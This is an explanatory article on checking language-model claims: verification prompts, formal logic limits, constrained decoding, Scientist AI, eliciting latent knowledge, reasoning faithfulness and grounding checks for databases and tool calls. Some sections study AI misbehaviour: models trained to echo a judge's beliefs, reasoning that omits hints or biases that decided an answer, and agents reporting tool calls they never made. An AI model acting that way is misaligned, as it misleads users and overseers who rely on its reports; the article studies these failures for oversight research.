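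To measure that quality, Allen and colleagues took 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They tested three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and a smaller model from the same family as each, using three styles of prompt. As a baseline, the same models judged each answer true or false in a single request.

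The score is macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies true answers and how well it identifies false ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing on these data would score about 0.5.

| Benchmark | Models | Score, single request | Score, verify and refute | Share of claims given a verdict, verify and refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
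| SimpleQA | large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Asking twice raises the score by about 0.06 on average but gives no verdict on almost half of the claims. The baseline had to judge all of them, including the hard ones, so the comparison favors asking twice. A fairer baseline would let the single-request judge skip the same number of claims, starting with those where it had the lowest confidence. Asking twice also uses about twice as much text and takes 2.5 to 3 times as long.

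Even the best-scoring judge gets many verdicts wrong. If a judge is right about 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that three verdicts are all right is only about 34%, so a conclusion that rests on all three is poorly supported. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do much better, but the same calculation applies to any error rate.

The large models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, and left a gap on about 11%, meaning they could do neither. In a breakdown of SimpleQA by topic, GPT models contradicted themselves on 59% of claims and almost never left a gap, while Claude models contradicted themselves on about 20% and left gaps on about 30%. Some of this may come from the prompts, since a model asked to argue against a claim will often find something. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so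 a classical reasoner that accepted all these answers as premises could almost immediately have derived anything.

Allen and colleagues also built a working reasoner and tested it on medication safety. They wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs, deliberately making some of the rules false, such as one stating that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and queried GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts between the rules and the model's answers, including conflicts over all 25 opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive and 11 beta-blockers that the rules implied were safe for people with asthma. The conflicts did not spread to other statements, so the program could keep using the rest.

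This experiment demonstrates well what a paraconsistent logic is for. It is weaker evidence that the method finds errors, because it used deliberately planted false rules and well-known facts about well-known drugs. The paper leaves a full analysis of errors to later work. The model's answers are also ungrounded, so when they conflict with the rules about Valium, a pharmacist still has to find out which is right.

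In this example, deriving the 712 statements took only six milliseconds, while asking the model about them took almost eight minutes.

### What Gödel, Tarski and Turing proved

No program can fully solve the problem of coherent deception. Parseltongue argues that this is because the obstacle lies in formal systems themselves, but the famous theorems about formal systems are not the reason.

Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, as J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, is that any consistent formal system that can express a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. A statement that is unprovable in one system is provable in another, if only one that adds it as an axiom, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the first theorem as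 showing that some truths can't be proved at all.

Gödel's theorems imply that if a checking language includes full arithmetic, some true statements will never pass, and the checker can't prove that its own rules are consistent. Anyone who wants such a proof needs a stronger system, which they then have to trust. The theorems don't apply to the parcel example, because its addition-only arithmetic is complete, but the clerk's typing error still passes every check.

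In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. So in a language with full arithmetic, no mechanical grammar can make lies inexpressible while still admitting every true sentence, because that grammar would amount to a definition of truth.

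Tarski's theorem allows truth for a language to be defined from outside that language. A programmer does this when she specifies that "s = 3" is true if the parcel left on 3 March. But to apply her definition, somebody has to know when the parcel left.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A checker therefore can't settle every claim about what software will do, such as that a program never reveals a password, though it can settle many. Rules about sick leave don't have this problem, because evaluating them always finishes.

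### Turing's ordinal logics

In the acknowledgements on PyPI, Parseltongue's author credits Turing's 1939 paper with the "main principles" of the work, and elsewhere describes the software as a literal implementation of that paper. The comparison is partly apt, but Turing's paper and Parseltongue add very different things to their systems.

Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, wanted to get round Gödel's theorems as far as possible. If a system can't prove its own consistency, a mathematician who trusts the system can add its consistency as a new axiom. The larger system can't prove its own consistency either, so she adds another axiom, and so on:

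- Stage 0 is the original system.
- Stage 1 adds the axiom that stage 0 is consistent.
- Stage 2 adds the axiom that stage 1 is consistent.
- Stage ω (omega) comes after all the finite stages and contains every axiom from them.
- Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent.

The labels are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. An ordinal logic is a uniform method for assigning a formal system to each description of an ordinal.

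Turing proved that some version of stage ω + 1 proves any true statement of the form "every whole number has property P", where a program can test for P. This seems to overcome Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Fermat's last theorem, which was still unproved in 1939, can be put in this form.

The words "some version" matter because stage ω has infinitely many axioms, so stating its consistency requires a program that lists them, and many programs produce the same list. Turing's program tests the cases of Fermat's theorem one by one and lists the usual axioms as long as every case holds. If it found a counterexample, it would switch to a system that asserts its own consistency, but such a system is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The new axiom at stage ω + 1 states that the listed axioms are consistent. It follows that there is no counterexample, so Fermat's theorem is true.

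But the program is a legitimate description of stage ω only if Fermat's theorem is true, so anyone who accepts the description has already assumed the result. Turing drew this conclusion himself and called the completeness theorem "of no value". Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that the truth of the statement is encoded in a non-standard description of the axioms, and that repeatedly adding consistency statements contributes nothing to proving it. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic by repeatedly adding a stronger axiom scheme, under which whatever the earlier system proves is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that his proof also depends on non-standard descriptions, even more intricately.

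Parseltongue also grows by adding axioms, but it takes them from documents. Turing required each extension to preserve validity, meaning that if everything the old system proves is true, everything the new one proves is also true. Taking an axiom from a document doesn't guarantee this. For example, if last year's handbook is still on the server and gives an outdated qualifying period of six months for parental leave, an axiom taken from it can introduce false conclusions into a system that previously had only true ones.

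The extensions also differ in the kind of knowledge they add. A consistency axiom concerns the system itself, so nobody could find out whether a parcel went by express by adding such axioms, however many of Turing's stages they went through. A line from the order record might settle it. For this purpose, adding documents is much more useful than anything in Turing's paper, but the paper's guarantees don't apply to it. It also doesn't need ordinals, because a company has a finite number of documents.

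A better comparison is the distinction Turing draws near the end of his paper between two parts of mathematical reasoning. Intuition makes judgements without a conscious chain of reasoning, and ingenuity arranges propositions so that the intuitive steps are hard to doubt. Since no formal system can eliminate intuition, he wants a logic to show clearly which steps rely on it and which are purely mechanical. Parseltongue similarly records when an analyst has vouched for a figure by hand. The principle is sensible for a checking language and doesn't depend on any of Turing's theorems.

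### Is consistent lying exponentially hard?

Parseltongue's claim that coherent deception becomes exponentially harder has a basis in complexity theory. A liar needs a story that differs from the truth but satisfies all the same constraints, and finding such a second solution can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

In the worst case, knowing the true story does not make it easier to find a second consistent one. To see why, take any difficult formula F and add a switch that is on or off. Then require that either the switch and all the claims in F are off, or the switch is on and F holds. Turning everything off is an obvious solution. A second solution exists exactly when F can be true, so finding one is as hard as solving F.

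Cryptographers create such worst cases deliberately. If a carrier digitally signs its tracking records, anyone can check a signature quickly, but forging one would, as far as anybody knows, require an impractically long search. Signatures are a good defence against invented sources, but they don't help if the carrier signs a record with the wrong date.

The claim fails in ordinary checking systems because a liar can use the checker to build a consistent false story. Suppose a program can decide whether any set of claims is consistent, and the story involves 200 yes-or-no facts. The liar starts with the false claim she cares about and checks that it doesn't conflict with anything already verified. For each of the other 199 facts, she writes "yes" if the checker finds no conflict and "no" otherwise. She never has to change an earlier answer, because if "yes" conflicts with a story that was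 consistent so far, "no" can't. The story is complete after at most 200 checks.

Lying consistently therefore takes at most about as many checks as there are facts. If each check takes a second, the whole story takes a little over three minutes. Designers of working systems choose restricted languages to make checking fast, which also makes consistent lying fast. If the first check shows that the lie contradicts the record, no amount of computing can make the two consistent.

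Often she doesn't need to search. If the record contains nothing about a parcel's weight and no rule depends on it, any plausible weight is consistent with everything else.

A weaker version of the author's claim is true, namely that a lie about a closely documented event is harder to maintain. If a van's departure appears in a warehouse log, a fuel receipt and a driver's timesheet, a liar who gives a false date has to make it agree with all three records or explain them away. The difficulty comes from the records, so adding details that nobody recorded doesn't make the story harder to keep consistent.

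### Counting the consistent worlds

Suppose a delivery involved twenty yes-or-no facts that no record covers, such as whether the driver took a break and whether the box got wet. Suppose also that the facts are independent, in the sense that no rule connects any of them. Each can go either way, so the number of complete stories consistent with the record is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

If twenty independent yes-or-no facts are missing from a record, 1,048,576 complete accounts are consistent with it. Exactly one describes what happened. The other 1,048,575 each contain at least one falsehood, and all of them pass the consistency check. Some accounts are more likely than others, but a check that uses only logic does not distinguish between them. Each further unrecorded fact doubles the number of consistent accounts, so the number of false accounts a liar could give without failing the check grows exponentially.

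Verifying a fact halves the number of possible stories. Verifying one leaves 524,288, verifying ten leaves 1,024, and verifying all twenty leaves only the true story. Rules also exclude stories, though usually fewer. For example, if the carrier's policy is that a parcel changes vans whenever the driver takes a break, this excludes the quarter of stories with a break and no change of van, leaving 786,432 of the original 1,048,576.

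In cases like this, missing information limits what a checker can catch much more than a lack of computing power does. An ordinary laptop can list a million stories in about a second, and a faster one would produce the same list sooner. One phone call to the driver would cut the list in half, if he remembers and tells the truth.

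## Building the restriction into decoding and training

AWS's checks and Parseltongue's engine examine claims that a language model has already written. Developers can also block a bad sentence while the model is writing it, or earlier still, train the model on data that marks where each claim comes from.

### Blocking the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, before each pick, a program works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the allowed ones so that they add up to 100%.

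A token is allowed only if some legal ending remains after it. In *ChopChop* (2025), which gives a general definition of constrained decoding, the word for such a beginning is "completable". A very small grammar for parcels shows how this works:

```
claim   →  s = day [order record, line number]
day     →  1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 31
number  →  1 | 2 | 3
```

After "s = 3", the program allows either the opening bracket or a 0 or 1, which would make 30 or 31. It blocks a 2 because March has no 32nd day. Every finished text is therefore a well-formed claim that points to one of the three lines in the order record.

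A claim that fits the grammar can still be false. Suppose that after "s =" the model gives 50% probability to 3, 20% to 6 and 30% to "early", as in "early March". The program removes "early", which raises 3 to about 71% and 6 to about 29%. If the parcel left on the 3rd, the false claim "s = 6" has become more likely by the same factor as the true claim "s = 3". The grammar also accepts "s = 6 [order record, line 2]" even when line 2 gives the 3rd.

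Requiring a pointer can do harm. A model with no source for a departure date still has to fill in a line number, because the grammar allows no other way to finish the sentence. A sensible grammar would include an option such as "no source".

Blocking one token at a time can also turn a hedge into a firm answer. Suppose the grammar allows "a = 5" and "a = unknown" but not "a = 5 or 6", which the model is most likely to write. After "a =", the model gives 5 a probability of 90% and "unknown" 10%. After the 5, it gives stopping a probability of only 5%, but the grammar allows nothing else, so the model writes "a = 5" 90% of the time. Without the grammar, it would write exactly "a = 5" only 4.5% of the time and "a = unknown" 10% of the time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that reduce this distortion by estimating the probabilities of whole texts,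 though an exact correction would take far too much computation.

### Legal moves and sound steps

*Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a paper on planning for robots, points out that a grammatical plan may still have the robot put an object down before grasping it. To block errors like this, the decoding program has to track the situation, such as whether the robot is holding the object, as well as the grammar.

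Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, built two programs that do so. The first plays chess. After every move, it updates the board, works out the legal replies, and allows only tokens that begin or continue one of them. Nine fairly small open models played against the chess engine Stockfish at five levels of difficulty, with 900 games in each condition.

| How the game ended for the language model | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
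|---|---|---|
| It attempted an illegal move | 897 | 0 |
| It lost by checkmate | 3 | 898 |
| Draw | 0 | 2 |

Without the constraint, the models made about five moves on average before attempting an illegal one. With it, they made only legal moves but won no games. Ma and Hu didn't let the models reason before moving, so the models probably played worse than they could have, but the result still shows that legality is weak evidence of quality.

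The second program checks proofs by resolution, a rule that combines two "or" statements. For example, from "the parcel went by express or by standard post" and "the parcel didn't go by standard post, or the label is wrong", resolution gives "the parcel went by express, or the label is wrong". The models had to prove that three pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only two. None of them managed this in 50 attempts without the constraint, and all of them did every time with it.

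With four pigeons and three holes, the list of legal steps became too long for the program to handle. Ma and Hu then stopped the models from writing longer statements than necessary, and a model with 7 billion parameters completed the proof. Its shortest proof contained 126 statements and its longest 627, and generation slowed from about 25 tokens per second to 5.5 on the longest. Without a constraint, ChatGPT-5 took 74 sound steps on the same problem and then wrote that it had derived a contradiction when it had not.

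The constraint produced finished proofs but no chess victories, perhaps because a small puzzle has a limited number of possible statements. If a program blocks repeats, as Ma and Hu's can, even random legal steps will eventually reach the contradiction that completes the proof, whereas random legal chess moves mostly lose. Ma and Hu report no comparison with random legal steps, so it's hard to tell how much the language models contributed to the proofs.

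The same method could block some bad claims about a parcel. A decoder that allowed only claims with a source, or claims entailed by earlier ones, would stop the chatbot from guessing "express" or concluding "by 4 March". But it would still allow the clerk's wrong date, because the order record counts as a source and, unlike a chessboard, can be wrong.

### What a strict format costs

Many developers suspect that strict formats make models reason worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. When the prompt merely asked for the format, 91.5% of the entries were correct. When a decoder enforced it, only 48% were correct, though every entry was well formed in both cases. With the format enforced, one request for a 30-minute meeting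 became an entry for 180 minutes, and 102 of the 104 wrong entries had the wrong duration and no other error.

The model was already producing well-formed entries every time, so blocking malformed ones would have changed almost nothing and can't explain this drop. Something else probably differed between the two conditions, such as the prompt, or a field order that the decoder imposed but the validity test ignored.

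Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, make this reasoning precise. They hold the prompt and the model's prior reasoning fixed. Let p be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step towards that answer. Under the constraint, the probability of the correct answer becomes

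p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. No Z is greater than 1, so the result can't be less than p. The main assumption is that the constraint allows the correct answer.

The theorem allows a large increase in confident errors, because any answer other than the exact one counts as wrong. In the hedge example, the constraint raises "a = 5" from 4.5% to 90% whether or not the parcel arrives on the 5th. If the correct answer was "unknown", its probability stays at 10%, which satisfies the theorem, but the chatbot now gives a false date most of the time instead of a vague one.

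Lee and colleagues tested where the loss comes from in practice. They gave ten models writing tasks and problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in four formats. On the reasoning problems, all six models with publicly available weights did worse on average than when they answered freely. Asking for a format lowered their scores by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it during decoding lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, so the loss is probably small for the best current models.

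Enforcement can still lower a model's score sharply. GPT-5.4 nano, one of those three, lost 59 points on mathematics when a decoder forced it to use XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The theorem by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it holds the reasoning fixed and here the model skipped it.

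The usual remedy is to let a model reason freely and format the result afterwards. When Lee and colleagues did this in two separate requests, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer tokens. The decoder starts enforcing the format only once the model has finished reasoning, which adds 5 to 20 tokens.

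Constraints that carry information about the answer can improve accuracy, by up to 17.4% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the decoder allowed only four-letter answers. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" had mixed results, and made one model 6.6% worse on competition mathematics.

All this suggests that a model using a checkable language should reason in ordinary words and write its formal claims at the end. But the checker can then check only those final claims, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

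### "Author A wrote X" and "X is true"

Training can teach a model a distinction that blocking tokens can't. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it's true. The paper offers a design and a mathematical argument, but not a working system.

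An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including their mistakes and lies. For Scientist AI, a program would first rewrite most sentences in the training data as records of who said what, and when. For example, the statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become a record that the Flat Earth Society published this claim on its website in 2025. The program would reserve plain factual sentences for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

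This would let the language express the clerk's typing error. "The clerk entered 3 March" is true, even though "the parcel left on 3 March" is false. A grounding check tests the first statement, but the chatbot tells the customer the second.

The data rarely show whether a reported claim is true, so Bengio and colleagues treat its truth as a latent statement, which the Predictor has to infer. Whenever the data contain "author A wrote X", a component called the Explainer must propose "X is true" as part of the explanation. The Predictor estimates how likely X is to be true, and training rewards estimates that help account for what people wrote. This trains the Predictor to evaluate plain factual statements even on subjects where the data contain only people's claims.

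The target for these estimates is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have after one starts with a prior probability and takes all the evidence into account. Suppose the parcel left on either the 3rd or the 6th, and each is equally likely at first. The clerk enters the wrong one of these dates once in 50 times, so after his entry the probability of the 3rd is 98%. A driver's handset, which is wrong only once in 1,000 times, then gives the 6th. If the two errors are independent, the odds for the 3rd are

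(0.98 × 0.001) : (0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.049 : 1

and its probability falls to about 5%. A consistency check would have reported only that the two sources disagree.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it reports its best approximation of the posterior, even when the posterior is wrong. They also require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. Otherwise the Predictor might learn to give answers that lead to particular outcomes instead of answers that are accurate.

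They assume that, with enough computation, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. From this they conclude that the Predictor will almost never be overconfident, meaning nearly certain of something when the posterior isn't. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because any such case would be a large gap between the two.

The main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing some specified harm would exceed a threshold even if a filter held back answers it judged risky. Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of producing a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R.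 For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

The theorem is reassuring only if R and C are small, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the data don't reveal.

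The distinction between facts and reports has practical difficulties too. Bengio and colleagues don't specify the program that would sort the data. It would have to decide, for instance, whether a scan from a driver's handset is a measurement or only a claim. The Predictor might also learn to treat "X is true" as meaning roughly "people like A tend to say X". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many reports, translations and measurements, but they present this as an assumption for experiments to test.

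### True answers and honest answers

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural approach to this problem is not guaranteed to work.

An honest answer, defined as the one the speaker thinks most likely, can be false. But the best guesses of a sufficiently capable model with enough information are all correct, so its honest answers are also the true ones. Developers might therefore hope to make models honest by rewarding true answers.

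But someone has to judge which answers are true. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes on the training examples. A model could earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These strategies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which a model using the second strategy would call correct.

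The theorem applies when the judge is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method doesn't favour one model over another that performs equally well. Training may then produce a model that tells the judge what the judge would believe. This means honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings or favour honest models for some other reason.

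Under a stronger companion theorem, if the judge makes mistakes in training and a model can learn their pattern, every model that performs as well as possible will imitate the judge. Suppose a clerk enters every weekend departure in the order record as a Monday. A model rewarded for agreeing with the record does best by answering Monday, even if it could infer from other data that the van left on Saturday.

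This matters for any training that rewards a model for passing a formal check, including fine-tuning on solver-verified reasoning. A sound solver reliably checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true, so rewarding a model for passing that check can't teach it to be honest about the premises.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem, but argue that their safety theorem doesn't depend on doing so. They also require a training objective whose single best Predictor matches the posterior on every question, including those that nobody can check. Such an objective would score an honest model above an imitator, so the impossibility theorem would not apply. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build that objective when the posterior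 is too hard to compute.

### Explanations that contain a verdict

A model might be easier to trust if its explanations carried the same information as a formal check. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to train models to write such explanations. Their models write an explanation and then a short claim that a program can check, such as how long a piece of code takes to run. A simple classifier tries to predict the program's verdict from the model's internal states, which are the numbers its network computes as it processes the explanation. Training adjusts the model to make this prediction easier.

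In the experiment on code, the classifier's accuracy reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the extra training. But the written explanations gave the correct running time in only about 18% of cases, when random guessing among the three options would have achieved 33%. For example, given a program that sorts a list, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass.

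Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code, so the wrong explanations are unsurprising. The more informative result is that giving the extra training goal 10,000 times as much weight didn't improve them. The goal affected the models' internal states but not their choice of words.

A classifier's success also doesn't show that the explanation caused the claim. To test this, Ananthula and Kumarappan used a simpler, artificial task and replaced the internal states for one explanation with those for another. When they did this in the first layer, the claim changed to match the new explanation in 73% to 89% of cases with the extra training, and in 31% without it. Replacing the states in the final layer had no effect on any model, because there was no later layer to pass the change on. Information can therefore be easy to read from a layer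 where it no longer affects the claim.

In a harder version of this task, models without the extra training always made the correct claim, but the classifier could identify the verdict from their explanations less than 5% of the time. A correct claim with a sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation contributed to the claim.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

For some questions, checking the logic a model claims to use can replace finding out what produced its answer, as supporters of checkable languages sometimes suggest. Anyone can check the steps of a resolution proof, so its validity doesn't depend on what happened inside the model that wrote it. Similarly, if the handbook and an employee's details entail that she can take parental leave, it hardly matters how the chatbot arrived at "yes".

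The suggestion fails when the rules leave a choice. Suppose two job applicants both meet every written requirement, and a model picks the younger one because of his age. It then writes a valid argument that he is qualified, with a source for every premise. The checker accepts this argument, but the model could have written an equally good one for the older applicant. The stated argument therefore can't be what decided between them, and the check doesn't show whether the model discriminates by age.

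Experiments suggest that models often leave out causes like this. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models disclosed the hint in 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 open models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

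Other experiments test whether the steps a model does state affect its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports an experiment that altered a model's internal states at each step in a way that should switch the answer to a particular alternative if the step mattered. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer switched as predicted for 76.9% of steps. Altering the relevant fact in the question itself switched the answer 83% of the time, so the stated steps had most of the influence that this method could detect. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the answer switched for 54.8% of steps, and the rate fell from 68% on problems with two steps to 30% on problems with six.

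A simpler method is to edit the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. On the same problems, this gave Qwen3-4B a score of 88.2%, about 11 points too high. One likely reason, according to *Why2Speak* (2026), is that damaged reasoning can change a model's behaviour merely because the format looks wrong. When the paper's experiments used neutral filler text as the comparison, the content of the reasoning had only a modest effect.

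These figures don't contradict the low rates for hints, because a model can rely on every step it states and still omit something that influenced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes these two properties, calling reasoning necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Valid reasoning can lack either property.

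A checkable language makes it easier to test what caused a model's answer. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor a model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. In a formal argument, each factor is a separate premise, so it can be changed on its own. If somebody changes the departure date in the order record from the 3rd to the 6th, the chatbot's delivery date should move from the 5th to the 8th. The employer could also swap the job applicants' ages and leave everything else the same. If the model's choice changes, age affected it, even though no premise mentioned age.

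When a conclusion follows mechanically, a more direct solution is to have the program derive it. Parseltongue's engine already does this with growth rates. If the chatbot supplies only the departure date, the type of service and the carrier's rule, and a solver works out "by 5 March", then the checked logic produced the date. But the model still chooses the premises, and the solver can't show why the model chose those and left out others.

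## Experiments on tracing claims to sources

To stop models from inventing premises, researchers have built grounding checks for databases, the tools a model uses, and ordinary documents. Each check compares what the model wrote with something the model can't alter.

| Source | What the model supplies | What the program compares | What may still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| database | a number and the identifier of an entry | the number and the entry's value | the sentence around the number |
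| tool, such as an email search | a claim and the identifier of a tool call | the claim and a signed record of the call | the request, or the tool's output |
| document | a quotation | the quoted words and the document's text | whether the quotation supports the claim |

### Numbers bound to database entries

A model can be given the right figure and still write a different one. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes a way to keep readers from mistaking such a figure for the official one.

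Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, gives the example of a user who asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. A program finds the answer in the World Bank's database and passes the model an entry containing the identifier 0328, the value 5.69201612823412, the indicator, the country and the year. The model has to wrap the number in a tag containing the identifier when it writes its answer. Solatorio calls the tagged number a claim-bound token.

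The verifier runs outside the model, in the software that displays the answer. It looks up the entry for each tagged number and compares the values. If they match, the software shows the number with a mark and details of the entry. If they don't match, or the entry doesn't exist, the software shows a warning. Untagged numbers appear without a mark, and readers should treat them as unverified. Only the software can add a real mark, and it ignores any imitation in the model's text. A reader might still mistake a tick typed by the model for a real mark, so the software should probably delete those ticks.

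A display policy determines what counts as a match. The strictest policy requires equality, which suits drug doses. Others allow rounding, a change of scale, such as writing a number in thousands, or a small error if the sentence includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's sample run, the policy required equality and the model's 5.69% did not match exactly, so the reader got a warning even though the figure was accurate.

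Looser policies can instead accept wrong figures. Solatorio first uses 6% as an example of a wrong figure for Philippine growth, and later shows it passing as verified under a policy that rounds to whole numbers. The rule also rounds both numbers before comparing them, so "6.4%" would pass as a match for 5.7, since both round to 6. Requiring the displayed number to equal the rounded entry would fix this.

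Solatorio proves several properties of the verifier:

- Soundness: a number gets the mark only if it matches a database entry under the policy.
- Completeness for honest tags: if the model tags a number with a real entry and the values match, the number gets the mark.
- Failing closed: a number with no tag, a false identifier or the wrong value never gets the mark.
- Monotonicity: loosening the policy never removes a mark.

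The proofs are short because most of what they establish is already in the verifier's definition. The properties are still useful, and the check is fast because it needs only one lookup per number.

None of these policies checks the words around the number. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% but used the tag for the Philippines, a policy that allowed rounding would still mark the number as verified, and a reader would have to open the entry to notice the error. In a milder case from the sample run, the model wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the entry doesn't describe the figure as a projection. The system also can't yet verify a number that the model has calculated, such as the difference between two years' growth rates.

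Solatorio presents a working sample but doesn't report any experiment in detail. The paper mentions early experiments in which models tagged their numbers "with reasonable recall", but gives no figure. Low recall wouldn't weaken the guarantee for tagged numbers, but it would make the guarantee less useful. If a model tags only two of the ten numbers in an answer, the reader has no assurance about the other eight.

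### Signed records of tool calls

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching a user's email. It may report a search it never ran, or report five results when a search returned three. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that catches many such errors.

When the model requests a tool call, separate software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few key facts such as the senders' names, and hashes (short fingerprints) of the request and the output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt.

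The published signing formula leaves out the number of results and the key facts. Anyone able to edit the stored receipts could therefore change three results to five and keep a valid signature, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate it. A model that only writes text can't make this change, and adding the two fields to the formula would fix the problem.

NabaOS also sorts claims by how the agent knows them, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.

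| How the agent knows | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| direct output | Alice sent you three emails. | The receipt records three results. |
| inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline. | The receipt contains the emails behind the inference. |
| testimony | Reuters expects interest rates to rise. | The agent fetched a Reuters page. |
| absence | No emails matched your search. | The search returned nothing. |
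| no basis | any claim without evidence from a tool | Nothing, so the software flags the claim. |

The test doesn't use another category, for analogies and comparisons. Sorting the claims lets a reader treat "Alice seems worried" as the agent's opinion instead of having to accept or reject it as a fact. But some of the checks are weak. The inference check confirms that Alice's emails exist, but not that they sound worried. And if the agent misspells her name in the search, the empty result will support the claim that she hasn't written.

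The model labels its own claims, and Basu found that between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model. The software treats responses without labels as having no basis. A model could also label an inference as direct output, which the software can only partly detect.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. There were no errors in 600 of them, and the other 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 scenarios for each kind.

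| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| a wrong fact | 89.1% |
| a wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| an inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the error-free scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Fetching a web page again to check a citation adds another 200 to 500 milliseconds. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of errors. That method raised false alarms on 12% of the error-free scenarios and added three to five seconds.

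Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which doesn't fit the table. Each kind of error has the same number of scenarios, so the overall rate should be the plain average, about 87%. The system also missed nearly 6% of invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Perhaps the software sometimes failed to identify which call a sentence referred to.

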